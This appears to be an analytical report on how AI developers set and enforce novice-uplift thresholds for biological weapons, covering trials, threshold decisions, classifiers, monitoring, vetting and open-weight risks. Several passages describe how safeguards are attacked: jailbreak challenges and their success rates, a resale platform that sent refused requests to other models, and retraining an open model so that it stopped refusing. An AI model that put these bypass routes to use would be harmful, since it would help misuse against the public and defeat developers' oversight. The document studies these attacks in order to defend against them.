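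For nuclear weapons, the fourth row is the chance of acquiring and smuggling the material. The model easily passed the checks on its instructions for all four types of weapon, so the differences between them came from the last two rows. The cut-offs for those rows are based on historical cases. Of 89 recorded biological plots in which somebody apparently meant to release an agent, 23 (about 26%) led to its use. For radiological plots, it was 3 of 42 (about 7%).

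Oddly, this makes the cut-off lowest for the weapons that past attackers were least able to use. The biological plans would have reached both radiological cut-offs (7% and 2%), while the radiological plans would have missed the first of the two biological cut-offs (26% and 4%). The two measures also don't capture uplift, because they give the estimated chances for plans written with the model without comparing them to plans written without it.

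The choice of experts also mattered. The technical experts gave the biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, and the specialists in terrorist operations gave them nearly 20%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure. The average, about 11%, would have been well above the cut-off. Their rule for material uplift is easier to defend than these additional checks, because it compares people with and without the model.

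Before release, Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model against the kinds of help that had caused the uplift and updating its content filter. Gupta and colleagues say the model no longer exceeded the same criteria when it was tested again.

### Which results would trigger which rule

The table applies three simple rules to published results for novices. The last column uses Gupta and colleagues' two conditions, but only for work done with the model from the start, because no other study tested revised plans separately.

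| Result | At least 2 times | At least 5 times | Significant, and at least a tenth of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planning trial, Opus 4 (25% to 63%) | Fires | Doesn't fire | Large enough, significance not reported |
| Anthropic's planning trial, Sonnet 4 (25% to 42%) | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Large enough, significance not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues' biology questions (about 5% to 17%) | Fires | Doesn't fire | Fires |
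| UK AI Security Institute's protocol writing (4.7 times the odds) | Fires if fewer than about 36% of the internet group succeeded | Doesn't fire | Fires at most baselines |
| Active Site's laboratory trial (6.6% to 5.2%) | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

The two trials from 2024 would not have triggered the third rule either, because neither found a significant gain. Even the experts in OpenAI's trial improved their accuracy by only just under a tenth of the scale.

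The uplift on some written work in 2025 would therefore have crossed a twofold threshold, but none of these results would have crossed a fivefold one. The laboratory trial would have crossed neither, although the upper end of its 95% confidence interval for the core tasks is 2.62 times, above 2 but below Anthropic's 2.8.

Nobody can apply Anterola and colleagues' full rule to these studies, but its 90th-percentile test can be applied to the laboratory trial. The trial's pooled estimate of uplift for a typical task was 1.42 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90th percentile is about 2.1, just over the suggested cut-off. A result that most people took as reassuring would therefore meet the numerical part of this cautious rule. The full rule still wouldn't be triggered, because the trial supplied the materials and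 didn't test formulation or delivery.

A lower cut-off also requires a larger trial. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, as in Active Site's trial of 153 people, researchers would need about 50 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift. They would need about 185 for a 2.8-fold uplift and about 500 for a doubling. These figures use the standard approximation for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

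## Raising safeguards when a crossing cannot be ruled out

Companies don't run trials that large before a release, so at launch they usually can't say whether a model has crossed the novice threshold. Once they can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, they apply the stronger safeguards, even if nobody has shown that the model is above it.

Anthropic's policy already included this rule when the company launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic explained then that a model needed the higher standard if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. Under this rule, an inconclusive result has the same consequence as a crossing, and a result only slightly below a threshold may too.

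### From cheap tests to a judgement

A developer usually gets to such a decision in five steps:

1. It runs automated tests, often while the model is still in training. If the model clearly fails a test that is easier than helping a real novice, the developer can rule out a crossing and stop there.
2. As models improve, the tests saturate and lose this power. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company still lists its models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, but notes that all of them beat the experts and that it reports the figure only to follow the trend.
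3. It turns to slower evidence, such as trials with people and long sessions in which biosecurity experts question the model.
4. If that evidence is mixed, senior staff have to make a judgement.
5. It activates the safeguards, and then applies them to later models that are at least as capable, usually without repeating the trial.

Early tests measure only what a model can do on the day of the test, so a developer may also need a margin for improvement after release. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude 3 triggered none of Anthropic's hard weapons tests, but in 2024 the company estimated a 30% chance that it would trigger at least one within three months as people learned to get more out of it.

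### Two Claude models, two answers

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, did not need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, but thought the next models might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company therefore began putting the safeguards in place before any model required them.

The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. The model scored above the cut-off on one of the long virology tasks, while its uplift in the planning trial was within the acceptable range, but too close to its limit for Anthropic to rely on. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the model for three days, with and without its refusals. Anthropic reports that they noted substantially increased risk in some parts of the route to a biological weapon, but also critical errors by the model that would still stop many attackers.

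Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and ran the same kinds of test on it. Sonnet 4 gave less uplift, and the Deloitte team saw some improvement over earlier models but not enough to increase harm. Anthropic therefore released Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard, though it released Opus 4 under ASL-3.

Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Nine months later, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed. It explained that it doesn't know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are, that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and that it has to test models on harmless stand-ins for the real work. More tests of the same kind would not resolve any of these problems. Anthropic said only that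 its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the novice threshold.

### How OpenAI moved the burden of proof

In September 2024 OpenAI responded to the same kind of uncertainty in the opposite way, rating o1-preview Medium, below High, based on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti argued on Planned Obsolescence that those tests could not show whether the model was High. The rating mattered because, under its framework at the time, OpenAI could not release a High model until it had added safeguards, whereas a Medium rating required no special measures.

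OpenAI had changed its approach by June 2025, when *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced that the company expected its upcoming models to reach High. Its strongest reasoning model at the time, o3, had not. OpenAI admitted that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from knowledge to a weapon. It also said it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. In July it launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. In August it did the same with GPT-5, again saying that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

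In 2024, a model not proven to have crossed the threshold was released without extra safeguards, but in 2025 the same lack of proof was a reason to add them. Better models explain part of the change, and the availability of safeguards may explain another part. OpenAI had already put early versions of these safeguards on o3 and other models below High, and had used that experience to improve its classifiers and fix problems in its human review. A company with working safeguards can classify a model as High and launch it the same day, whereas in 2024 that classification would have delayed the launch. Whether a developer says it can't rule out a crossing probably depends partly on whether its safeguards are ready.

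OpenAI applies the same logic to individual tests. When it counts refusals as correct answers, as it did with GPT-Rosalind-6 in October 2026, it assumes the worst where evidence is missing.

### Google's different answer

In November 2025, three months after OpenAI put GPT-5 at High, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below its own first weapons tier. The two judgments don't have to conflict. Anterola and colleagues point out, in discussing cyberattacks, that OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do, while Google's requires additional expected harm at severe scale. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold and not Google's. Google words its weapons threshold much like its cyber threshold, so it could in principle judge a knowledgeable model to be below it because novices would still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI has less room to make that argument because its tests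 mostly measure knowledge.

According to Hindustan Times, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that increased their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

The rule is only as strict as the standard of evidence each company sets for itself. One developer may accept that practical obstacles rule out a crossing, while another may insist on a trial that finds no crossing. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and often check them with private tests. Outsiders can't tell how hard a company looked for a crossing before ruling it out.

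### Treating new models like old ones

Anthropic's 2026 documents rarely claim that a model has crossed the novice threshold, which the company now calls CB-1. In April, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether any given model passes CB-1, but it still deployed Claude Opus 4.7 as a model with CB-1 capabilities. In its Transparency Hub summaries for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) says it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes". It justifies applying the safeguards by comparing models. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, the September flagship, as able to help novices because it is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" that way.

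Those earlier models also got their status by comparison, ultimately with Opus 4. Since that launch, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for every model with similar or greater general capabilities, which it checks with automated tests. This is sound reasoning about safeguards, because if Anthropic can't rule out that Opus 4 crosses the threshold, it can't rule it out for a stronger model either. But treating model after model as CB-1 adds no evidence, because each decision carries forward the same unresolved judgement about Opus 4, though readers could mistake the decisions for separate findings.

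Later models gave Anthropic some new reasons for concern. Opus 4.6 exceeded the human level on all four LAB-Bench tasks, up from three for Opus 4, and *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the document for Mythos Preview, lists the threshold as "likely crossed". Even so, Anthropic's wording has been inconsistent. In June 2026 it said it thought Claude Sonnet 5 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to produce known weapons, but a month later it was again unsure whether any model could.

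The trigger has also begun to affect the cheapest models. Anthropic kept Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 at its release in October 2025, after it scored 0.76 on a long virology task, just below the 0.8 cut-off. A year later the company treated the model's successor, Haiku 5.5, as CB-1 after it did about as well as Sonnet 5, or better, on four automated tests. Anthropic ran no tests with human participants because Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier. Running a trial to show that a small model doesn't need classifiers may cost more than switching them on.

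| Date | Model | What the developer decided about its novice threshold |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Below High |
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Below |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out a crossing |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Below |
| June 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Still below High |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |
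| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kept under the older safeguards |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Below |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Treated as CB-1, though "hard to be confident" |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, all three models (OpenAI) | Treated as High |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as CB-1 |
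| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Treated as CB-1 |
| October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 (OpenAI) | Kept at High |

Anthropic concludes that none of its models reaches CB-2, the next threshold, which covers novel weapons. Yet it gives Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than CB-1 alone brings, restricting research that could be used for good or harm. Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have only the narrower set. The company thus now adds precautions in proportion to what each model can do, even without declaring that a model has crossed the threshold. This fits its February 2026 policy, which, according to the outside summary *RSP Evaluations*, put less weight on binary verdicts about thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

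### Why act before the evidence is in

The case for the rule is that a developer that misses a crossing may contribute to an attack that kills thousands of people, while one that acts too early annoys some users and spends money on classifiers. Anthropic adds that a biological attack may come without early warning signs, so a developer can't count on noticing its mistake in time.

A simple formula makes the argument precise. Let $q$ be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, $M$ the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Raising the safeguards is worthwhile if $qM > (1-q)F$, which is the same as

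$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If missing a crossing is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the safeguards are worth having whenever the probability of a crossing is above 2%, even if the developer thinks its model probably hasn't crossed the threshold.

People can reasonably disagree about the values in the formula. If missing a crossing is only five times as bad as raising safeguards unnecessarily, the probability of a crossing has to exceed about 17% to justify raising them. $M$ counts only the harm that the safeguards would prevent, so it is smaller if attackers can easily get round them or use another company's model.

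Raising safeguards early also gives a developer time to improve them. Anthropic says that acting early allowed it to develop, test and refine its protections before it needed them. By February 2026 it had found that the jailbreaks discovered by paid outside testers and other red-teamers took longer to fix than it had hoped. It was better to learn this with a model that might not have been dangerous than with one that certainly was. A developer that waited for a clear crossing would have to delay its release or start building safeguards when it already needed them finished.

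Hindustan Times suggests that developers could instead release models more slowly, or withhold a model with a big jump in biological ability until researchers have measured its uplift. This would give researchers time to gather real evidence, and it would also protect against harms that classifiers miss. But Active Site took six months to publish the results of its trial, which is a long time to hold back a model. Putting safeguards on a model of uncertain danger gives much of the protection without the wait.

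### A trigger that is hard to switch off

The main objection to this rule is that no developer can show that its model has not crossed the threshold. Models already score near the maximum on the easy tests, the harder tests only approximate the real work, and a developer can always imagine an attacker more capable than the people in its trial. The rule may therefore trigger safeguards because no remaining test can rule out a crossing, even if the model has not crossed the threshold. A lack of proof is then enough to keep those safeguards in place indefinitely.

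The laboratory trial of 153 novices is the obvious test case. Its result was as reassuring as anyone could reasonably have expected, but no developer with a novice trigger relaxed its safeguards.

The formula helps to judge whether they should have. Suppose that a developer thought there was a 30% chance that its model tripled novices' odds of success, and a 70% chance that it made no difference. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it would have missed one 27% of the time. If the models made no difference, it would have found nothing about 95% of the time. After it found nothing, the probability of a tripling should fall to

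$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.27}{0.3 \times 0.27 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 0.11.$$

For a doubling of the odds, which the trial would have missed 64% of the time, the probability falls only from 30% to 22%.

A developer that raises safeguards at a 2% probability should keep them whether it worries about a doubling or only a tripling of the success rate. One with a 17% threshold should keep them if a doubling is enough to worry about, and drop them if it cares only about a tripling. The trial did provide evidence, but whether it was enough to act on depends on how much worse it is to drop needed safeguards than to keep unneeded ones. Researchers would need about 900 participants to bring the probability of a doubled success rate from 30% to below 2%, by the same approximation that gave 500 for an ordinary trial.

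The developers also had a more direct reason to keep the safeguards in place, because they had since released better models than the mid-2025 ones tested in the trial. Any trial will have this problem as long as models improve faster than researchers can publish, because a null result applies only to the models tested, and few people still use those by the time it is published.

In practice, this makes the trigger permanent for frontier models. That may be reasonable, because if each generation helps novices more than the last, the trigger should stay on once it has fired. The more serious problem is that the verdict becomes less informative to people outside the companies. A legislator who hears that every new model from OpenAI and Anthropic is in the novice tier learns that the companies are being careful, but not whether a novice with one of those models is any closer to having a weapon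 than in 2025.

### Has any developer gone back?

No developer appears to have withdrawn its novice-tier safeguards from a model after new evidence. Anthropic reserved the right to do so for Opus 4 but doesn't seem to have done it. In later documents, it instead uses Opus 4 as the reference point for deciding which other models need these safeguards.

Developers have loosened some safeguards in minor ways. Anthropic's original plan for ASL-3 included a second layer of monitoring that reviewed conversations after the fact. By February 2026 the company had given this layer lower priority because its results were not actionable enough. It had also changed its classifiers repeatedly, partly to make them cheaper. Neither change followed from a finding that the models were less dangerous than Anthropic had thought.

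Anthropic's decision to leave radiological and nuclear weapons out of its first tier came closer to a reversal on the merits. It reasoned that knowledge can speed up work on chemical and biological weapons far more than work on radiological and nuclear weapons, which is held back by access to materials. Critics make the same argument about novices in general, and here a developer accepted it for these two types of weapon. But Anthropic narrowed the threshold based on a general analysis of the threats, without measuring what any model could do. It says it is still working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

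Anthropic has sometimes given new models lighter safeguards than older ones. Haiku 4.5 launched under ASL-2 five months after Opus 4 launched under ASL-3, and Opus 5 had narrower biology safeguards than Fable 5, which was released a month earlier. In both cases the newer model was less capable, at least in biology. Anthropic distinguishes between models at launch, but it has not removed protections from a model already in use.

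One remedy would be to state in advance what result would end the precaution. Anthropic has done this for the tier above, where it would count novel-weapons capability as ruled out if protocols written by doctoral-level biologists in a trial contained at least 1.8 critical errors on average. In the trial reported in February 2026, they contained about three times as many. That standard may not last. MCNAIR's outside review of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 stresses how far the case for staying below CB-2 depends on evaluations that need a great deal of human work. Still, the standard lets outsiders see what result would reassure Anthropic. The company once published a threshold for novices too, the uplift of 2.8 times, but it applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 even though the model's result was below that threshold.

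## Why safeguards on hosted models stop novices better than experts

Once a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed the novice threshold, it puts deployment safeguards on the hosted version. This version runs on the developer's own servers, so every request and answer passes through systems the developer controls. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which accompanied Claude Opus 4, Anthropic interprets its policy as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes from a model's help to a CBRN weapon. It doesn't claim to block every route, and it says nobody can yet quantify the risk with confidence.

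The main safeguards are trained refusals, classifiers, account monitoring and vetted access for scientists. All four hinder novices more than experts, though for different reasons.

### Trained refusals

A model trained to refuse can judge a request only from the conversation, and it can refuse outright or answer in general terms. OpenAI wants its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests. On dual-use subjects, which are relevant to medicine as well as weapons, it wants them to give the public a high-level explanation but leave out step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting.

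OpenAI says it withholds this detail to prevent misuse by novices while still supporting experts' understanding. A virologist can often turn an outline into a working experiment, but a beginner usually can't, so the same answer is much more useful to the virologist. OpenAI accepts that gap because it wants its models to be useful to scientists.

Refusals are easy to bypass without other safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that anyone could go online and find effective universal jailbreaks for most AI models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried a large set of jailbreaks on a Claude model, using questions about chemical weapons, and the model refused only 14% of the attempts. When they added classifiers that had not seen these jailbreaks in training, the system refused more than 95%.

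### Classifiers on requests and answers

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built their classifiers in four steps:

1. They wrote a list of rules in plain language, which they call a constitution, setting out what users may and may not get. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. They had a language model write many examples of both kinds, then varied the wording and language and added known jailbreaks.
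3. They trained one classifier on requests and another on answers.
4. In use, the first classifier scores each request before the model answers. The second scores the answer while the model is still writing it, and the system cuts the answer off if the score passes a set limit.

Safeguards also depend on the software around the classifier. A programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one tester had found a universal jailbreak.

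The first version of Constitutional Classifiers judged answers without looking at the questions, but an answer can seem harmless until it is read with its question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) so introduced a version that judges the two together. A detector that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious cases, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system combines both scores to decide whether to block. In a month-long test on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

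The table shows block rates from 2025. The first row comes from Sharma and colleagues, and the others from Anthropic's tests of the classifiers it was preparing to release that May.

| Test | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| New jailbreak attempts on chemical weapons | Over 95% |
| Questions from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised in about 10,000 ways | 99.7% |
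| Jailbreaks that had drawn useful detail from an earlier system | 98.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| WMDP benchmark | 64.6% |

The classifiers blocked nearly everything openly about weapons. They blocked a smaller share of the questions in the last two tests, which Anthropic had expected because both tests leave out the most hazardous questions. But those tests are also the closest to what a trained person would ask. More than a quarter of the practical virology questions got through, although a novice could learn from some of them too.

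A block rate measures only known kinds of attack, so Anthropic also pays people to find new ones. In a public challenge in early 2025, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic cautions that the classifiers in its products were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to beat.

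In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the newer system, meaning an attack that answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. No attack answered all eight. Testers had found 13 such weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would produce three or four in 198,000. If the new system were no stronger, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time, so it is probably stronger, but this comparison alone is weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues also say that expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

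### Account monitoring

Monitoring covers an account's activity over time. OpenAI may ban an account after a human review, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat a ban as a delay. Their hypothetical developer checks users' identities, so someone who loses an account has trouble opening another and may arouse suspicion by trying. To estimate the delay, one team of testers tries to get past the identity checks. Another team attacks the classifiers and keeps its access throughout, so that it doesn't spend the test opening new accounts. The developer then adjusts the second team's results by adding the hours it would have lost to bans.

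If a reviewer sees a run of flagged biology questions from a virologist, the user's laboratory work is an obvious innocent explanation, which a novice lacks. This disadvantages novices only slightly, since innocent users such as students and hobbyists have no history of laboratory work either. Experts benefit more from being able to pass off their questions as ordinary research, because monitoring starts from flagged requests and theirs may never be flagged.

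Monitoring also works by account, so a banned user may come back under another name. It doesn't always produce useful results either, which is why Anthropic gave a lower priority to reviewing conversations after the fact.

### Vetted access for scientists

Classifiers that block dangerous biology also block some legitimate research, so developers let approved users past them. Anthropic staff manually check whether an applicant's organisation is legitimate and complies with company policy, and how well it protects its computer systems. Users at approved organisations can then use the model without the real-time classifiers, though Anthropic still monitors their use and watches for leaked credentials. OpenAI applies the same idea to a whole model, GPT-Rosalind-6.

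A lone novice would fail the first vetting check because he has no laboratory or employer to vouch for him, while a malicious expert at a respectable institution might pass every check. Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax attacker, had the kind of credentials that vetters look for.

Even an honest applicant may not know what their work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Vetting is good at keeping out people with no connection to science but much worse at judging the intentions of the people it lets in.

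### Why a novice loses more

Sharma and colleagues name three things a non-expert would need from a model before it could help significantly with a weapon. The answers must be reliable, because the person can't check them. They must also cover the great majority of the questions that come up, and be detailed and specific. A safeguard that undermines any one of these can stop a novice, while an expert may need none of them.

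The first reason is that novices need more help, and Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers. Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes 50 hours, the average in the public challenge, and that each answer after that takes three hours, the shortest time anyone in the challenge took to get the last question answered after solving the other seven. A novice who needs 48 answers then spends 194 hours getting past the safeguards, while an expert who needs four spends 62. If the expert's four questions look like ordinary research and the classifiers let them through, the expert spends no time on the safeguards.

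Whether 194 hours is enough to put somebody off depends on the person. Clymer and colleagues suggest how a developer could estimate this. The developer first works out how a novice's chance of success grows with the hours spent, both without the model and with an unguarded one. It then uses testers' results to add the hours it takes to get past the safeguards, and combines this with experts' guesses about how long such people would keep trying. Those guesses are the weakest input, for the same reason that nobody knows how many novices would persist with a weapons project at all.

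Users need to know whether an answer is right as much as they need to get one. Participants in the public challenge had an automated grader that told them how complete each answer was, and they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback on the sixth question. A novice working alone would have no grader, while an expert can do much of the grading himself.

Many jailbreaks make the model's answers less accurate, which probably hurts novices more than experts. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 very hard multiple-choice science questions, which it normally answered with 74.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32.3% under another, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. If a project needed ten such answers, the chance of getting them all right would fall from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 1,250 under the milder jailbreak. An expert can notice a bad answer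 and ask again, but a novice would probably build on it.

Anthropic tested this on 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. A third had only the internet, a third had a model without safeguards, and a third had a guarded model with a tool that applied a jailbreak made by an expert tester. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the internet group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems.

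This trial is the best available evidence that safeguards can still protect against a novice who has bypassed them. But with eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model, and Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may degrade the answers less. The trial included no biologists, so it can't show how much more an expert would have got out of the same degraded model.

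People who find a working jailbreak can share it, which narrows the gap between novices and experts. In May 2025 Anthropic expected effective public jailbreaks for its guarded models to exist on no more than one day in every five to ten, because it would fix each one quickly. If they exist on one day in ten, a novice who needs help on 30 days gets it on about three. An expert who needs a single session and can wait two weeks has roughly a three in four chance of getting it if the days are independent, which they probably aren't. Anthropic later found that jailbreaks took longer to fix than it had hoped, so the protection may have been weaker than this for both.

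### Where the claim is weaker

Skill in biology and skill at defeating safeguards are different, but the argument treats "novice" as one kind of person. OpenAI says that most expert testers of its safeguards lack biological knowledge and may not be able to judge whether an answer is harmful, while most biologists have little experience of attacking models. It pairs the two for its most sophisticated tests. Attackers could team up in the same way, and such a group would be harder to stop than either person alone. Clymer and colleagues assume that testers are on average more competent than the novices they stand in for. That seems reasonable for most novices, but less so for someone who has spent years breaking into software and has never taken a biology course.

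The argument also assumes that novices need help over more than one session, but Anthropic can't rule out that one would be enough. It says its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. If a little guidance were enough for novices, safeguards would have less of an advantage against them than against experts.

### Five cases of working scientists

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for biology that could also have served a weapons programme. It says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. All the researchers were working scientists who had reached Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic did not name the people, institutions or countries involved, and it does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

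| Case | The work, in general terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for altering a virus | The classifier blocked it |
| 2 | Planning experiments on how a virus adapts to new hosts | The classifiers kept the researcher on weaker models |
| 3 | A grant application on how viruses evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
| 4 | Designing compounds from animal venoms, with painkillers as a stated aim | The work went largely unimpeded |
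| 5 | Redesigning toxins on a computer for a national research programme | The work went largely unimpeded |

The last three cases fit the claim that experts get through more easily. In the third, the application proposed to weaken a virus, and the classifiers let it pass. In the fourth and fifth, Anthropic says the classifier let the work through "by design", because it is meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons and these researchers were working on new compounds. In May 2025 the company had thought it unlikely that anyone would get significant uplift through seemingly benign questions, because it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts. That judgement was about the known weapons covered by the novice tier, so it gives little reassurance about experts working outside that tier.

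The first two cases don't fully fit the claim, because the classifiers hindered experts in both. The researcher in the second case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had kept under its older safeguards. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help with data, ideas and study design. The classifiers stopped experts when their work fell into the categories the classifiers were built to block. How much help an expert can get therefore depends largely on how broadly the developer defines those categories.

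Blocking these researchers did not end their work. The request in the first case came from a platform that resold access to Claude, and its operator was back within days of Anthropic's bans. The platform began using more permissive models from other companies for requests that Claude was likely to refuse, while Claude helped edit papers from the same virus research. A novice could use such a platform too, but this one served professional researchers.

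Anthropic then searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Scripps News reported all 35 as potentially concerning, but Anthropic describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and says some had notable dual-use potential. It does not take the cases as evidence that Claude is about to enable a biological attack.

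No safeguard can detect a user's intent directly. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, the company's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that nobody announces a wish to build a biological weapon the way a comic book character would. Vaccine research can look much the same as weapons research. In the fourth and fifth cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions. Somebody doing identical work in a country where Claude is available would not have broken that rule.

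The five cases can't show how much better the safeguards work on novices. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it didn't publish how many novices tried and failed. It may have seen few novices because the safeguards discouraged them, or because few ever tried. Anthropic also says that open malicious intent often indicates an unsophisticated user, which suggests that its methods would catch a careless novice sooner than a careful expert. That is plausible, but the report has no figures on it.

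### A reason for the order

The first weapons tier, which covers help to novices, has the safeguards that suit it best. According to ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents, Anthropic pairs them because help to novices could greatly increase the number of capable attackers, and there is no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. Safeguards that slow each user down and make the model's help less reliable are a sensible answer to a danger that comes from large numbers of unskilled people.

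In the earlier formula for when precautions are worthwhile, the benefit, $M$, counts only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that they would prevent 90% of the harm from novices and 30% of the harm from experts. Experts would then have to pose three times as much risk as novices for the safeguards to prevent as much harm from them. Nobody has measured the real figure for experts.

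If the trigger were uplift to experts, a developer would have to block much more ordinary biology, as Anthropic now does on Claude Fable 5, and rely on vetting to give legitimate scientists access. After the September cases, Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. These measures burden researchers more and are still weak against a malicious insider, so it is reasonable to introduce them later, when models can do more for experts.

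Because safeguards on hosted models stop novices better than experts, a developer whose main safeguards are classifiers and refusals would have good reason to guard against novices first, even if it believed experts were the greater threat.

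## Open-weight models, whose safeguards can be removed

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer has no accounts to monitor or ban and can't put a classifier between the user and the model. Refusals are the only deployment safeguard that comes with the weights, and they are easy to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within a few hundred steps of further training.

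Hosted safeguards work best against novices, but open weights remove that advantage. The novice in the earlier example spent 194 hours getting past the safeguards. With an open model, one skilled person can remove the refusals and upload the result, and novices who download it spend no time on safeguards. People have already published "uncensored" versions of several open models.

Developers also cannot reverse a mistaken release of open weights, because they cannot withdraw files that thousands of people have copied. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, argues that biological misuse is a fairly low-stakes problem for hosted models, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the developer can then withdraw the model. Anterola and colleagues let their exposure factor rise above 1 for open weights partly because a release is permanent. Users can copy and retrain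 such a model, remove its safety measures, and build it into software that acts by itself.

A developer whose model reaches a novice threshold can therefore only withhold the weights or make the model less capable before releasing them. A false alarm can lead it to cancel an open release, and it cannot correct a missed crossing once the weights are public.

### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI had to make this decision in August 2025, when it released the two open-weight gpt-oss models. Weeks earlier, it had applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent. Under its framework, OpenAI has to test a model again before releasing the weights, and should account for what attackers could do by retraining it.

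*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated these risks. Other developers had estimated the danger of open models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures the model as released, but a determined attacker would modify it first. They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and has millions of dollars to spend on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

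An attacker who can remove a model's safeguards is not a novice, but it was right to assume such an attacker, because a novice could use whatever the attacker shared.

The team first retrained the larger model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it still answered difficult science questions as well as before. They then tried to make it as good at biology as they could, using specialised training data and a web browser. They compared this version with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High, and with other models and human experts.

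| Compared with | Tests | Result for the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
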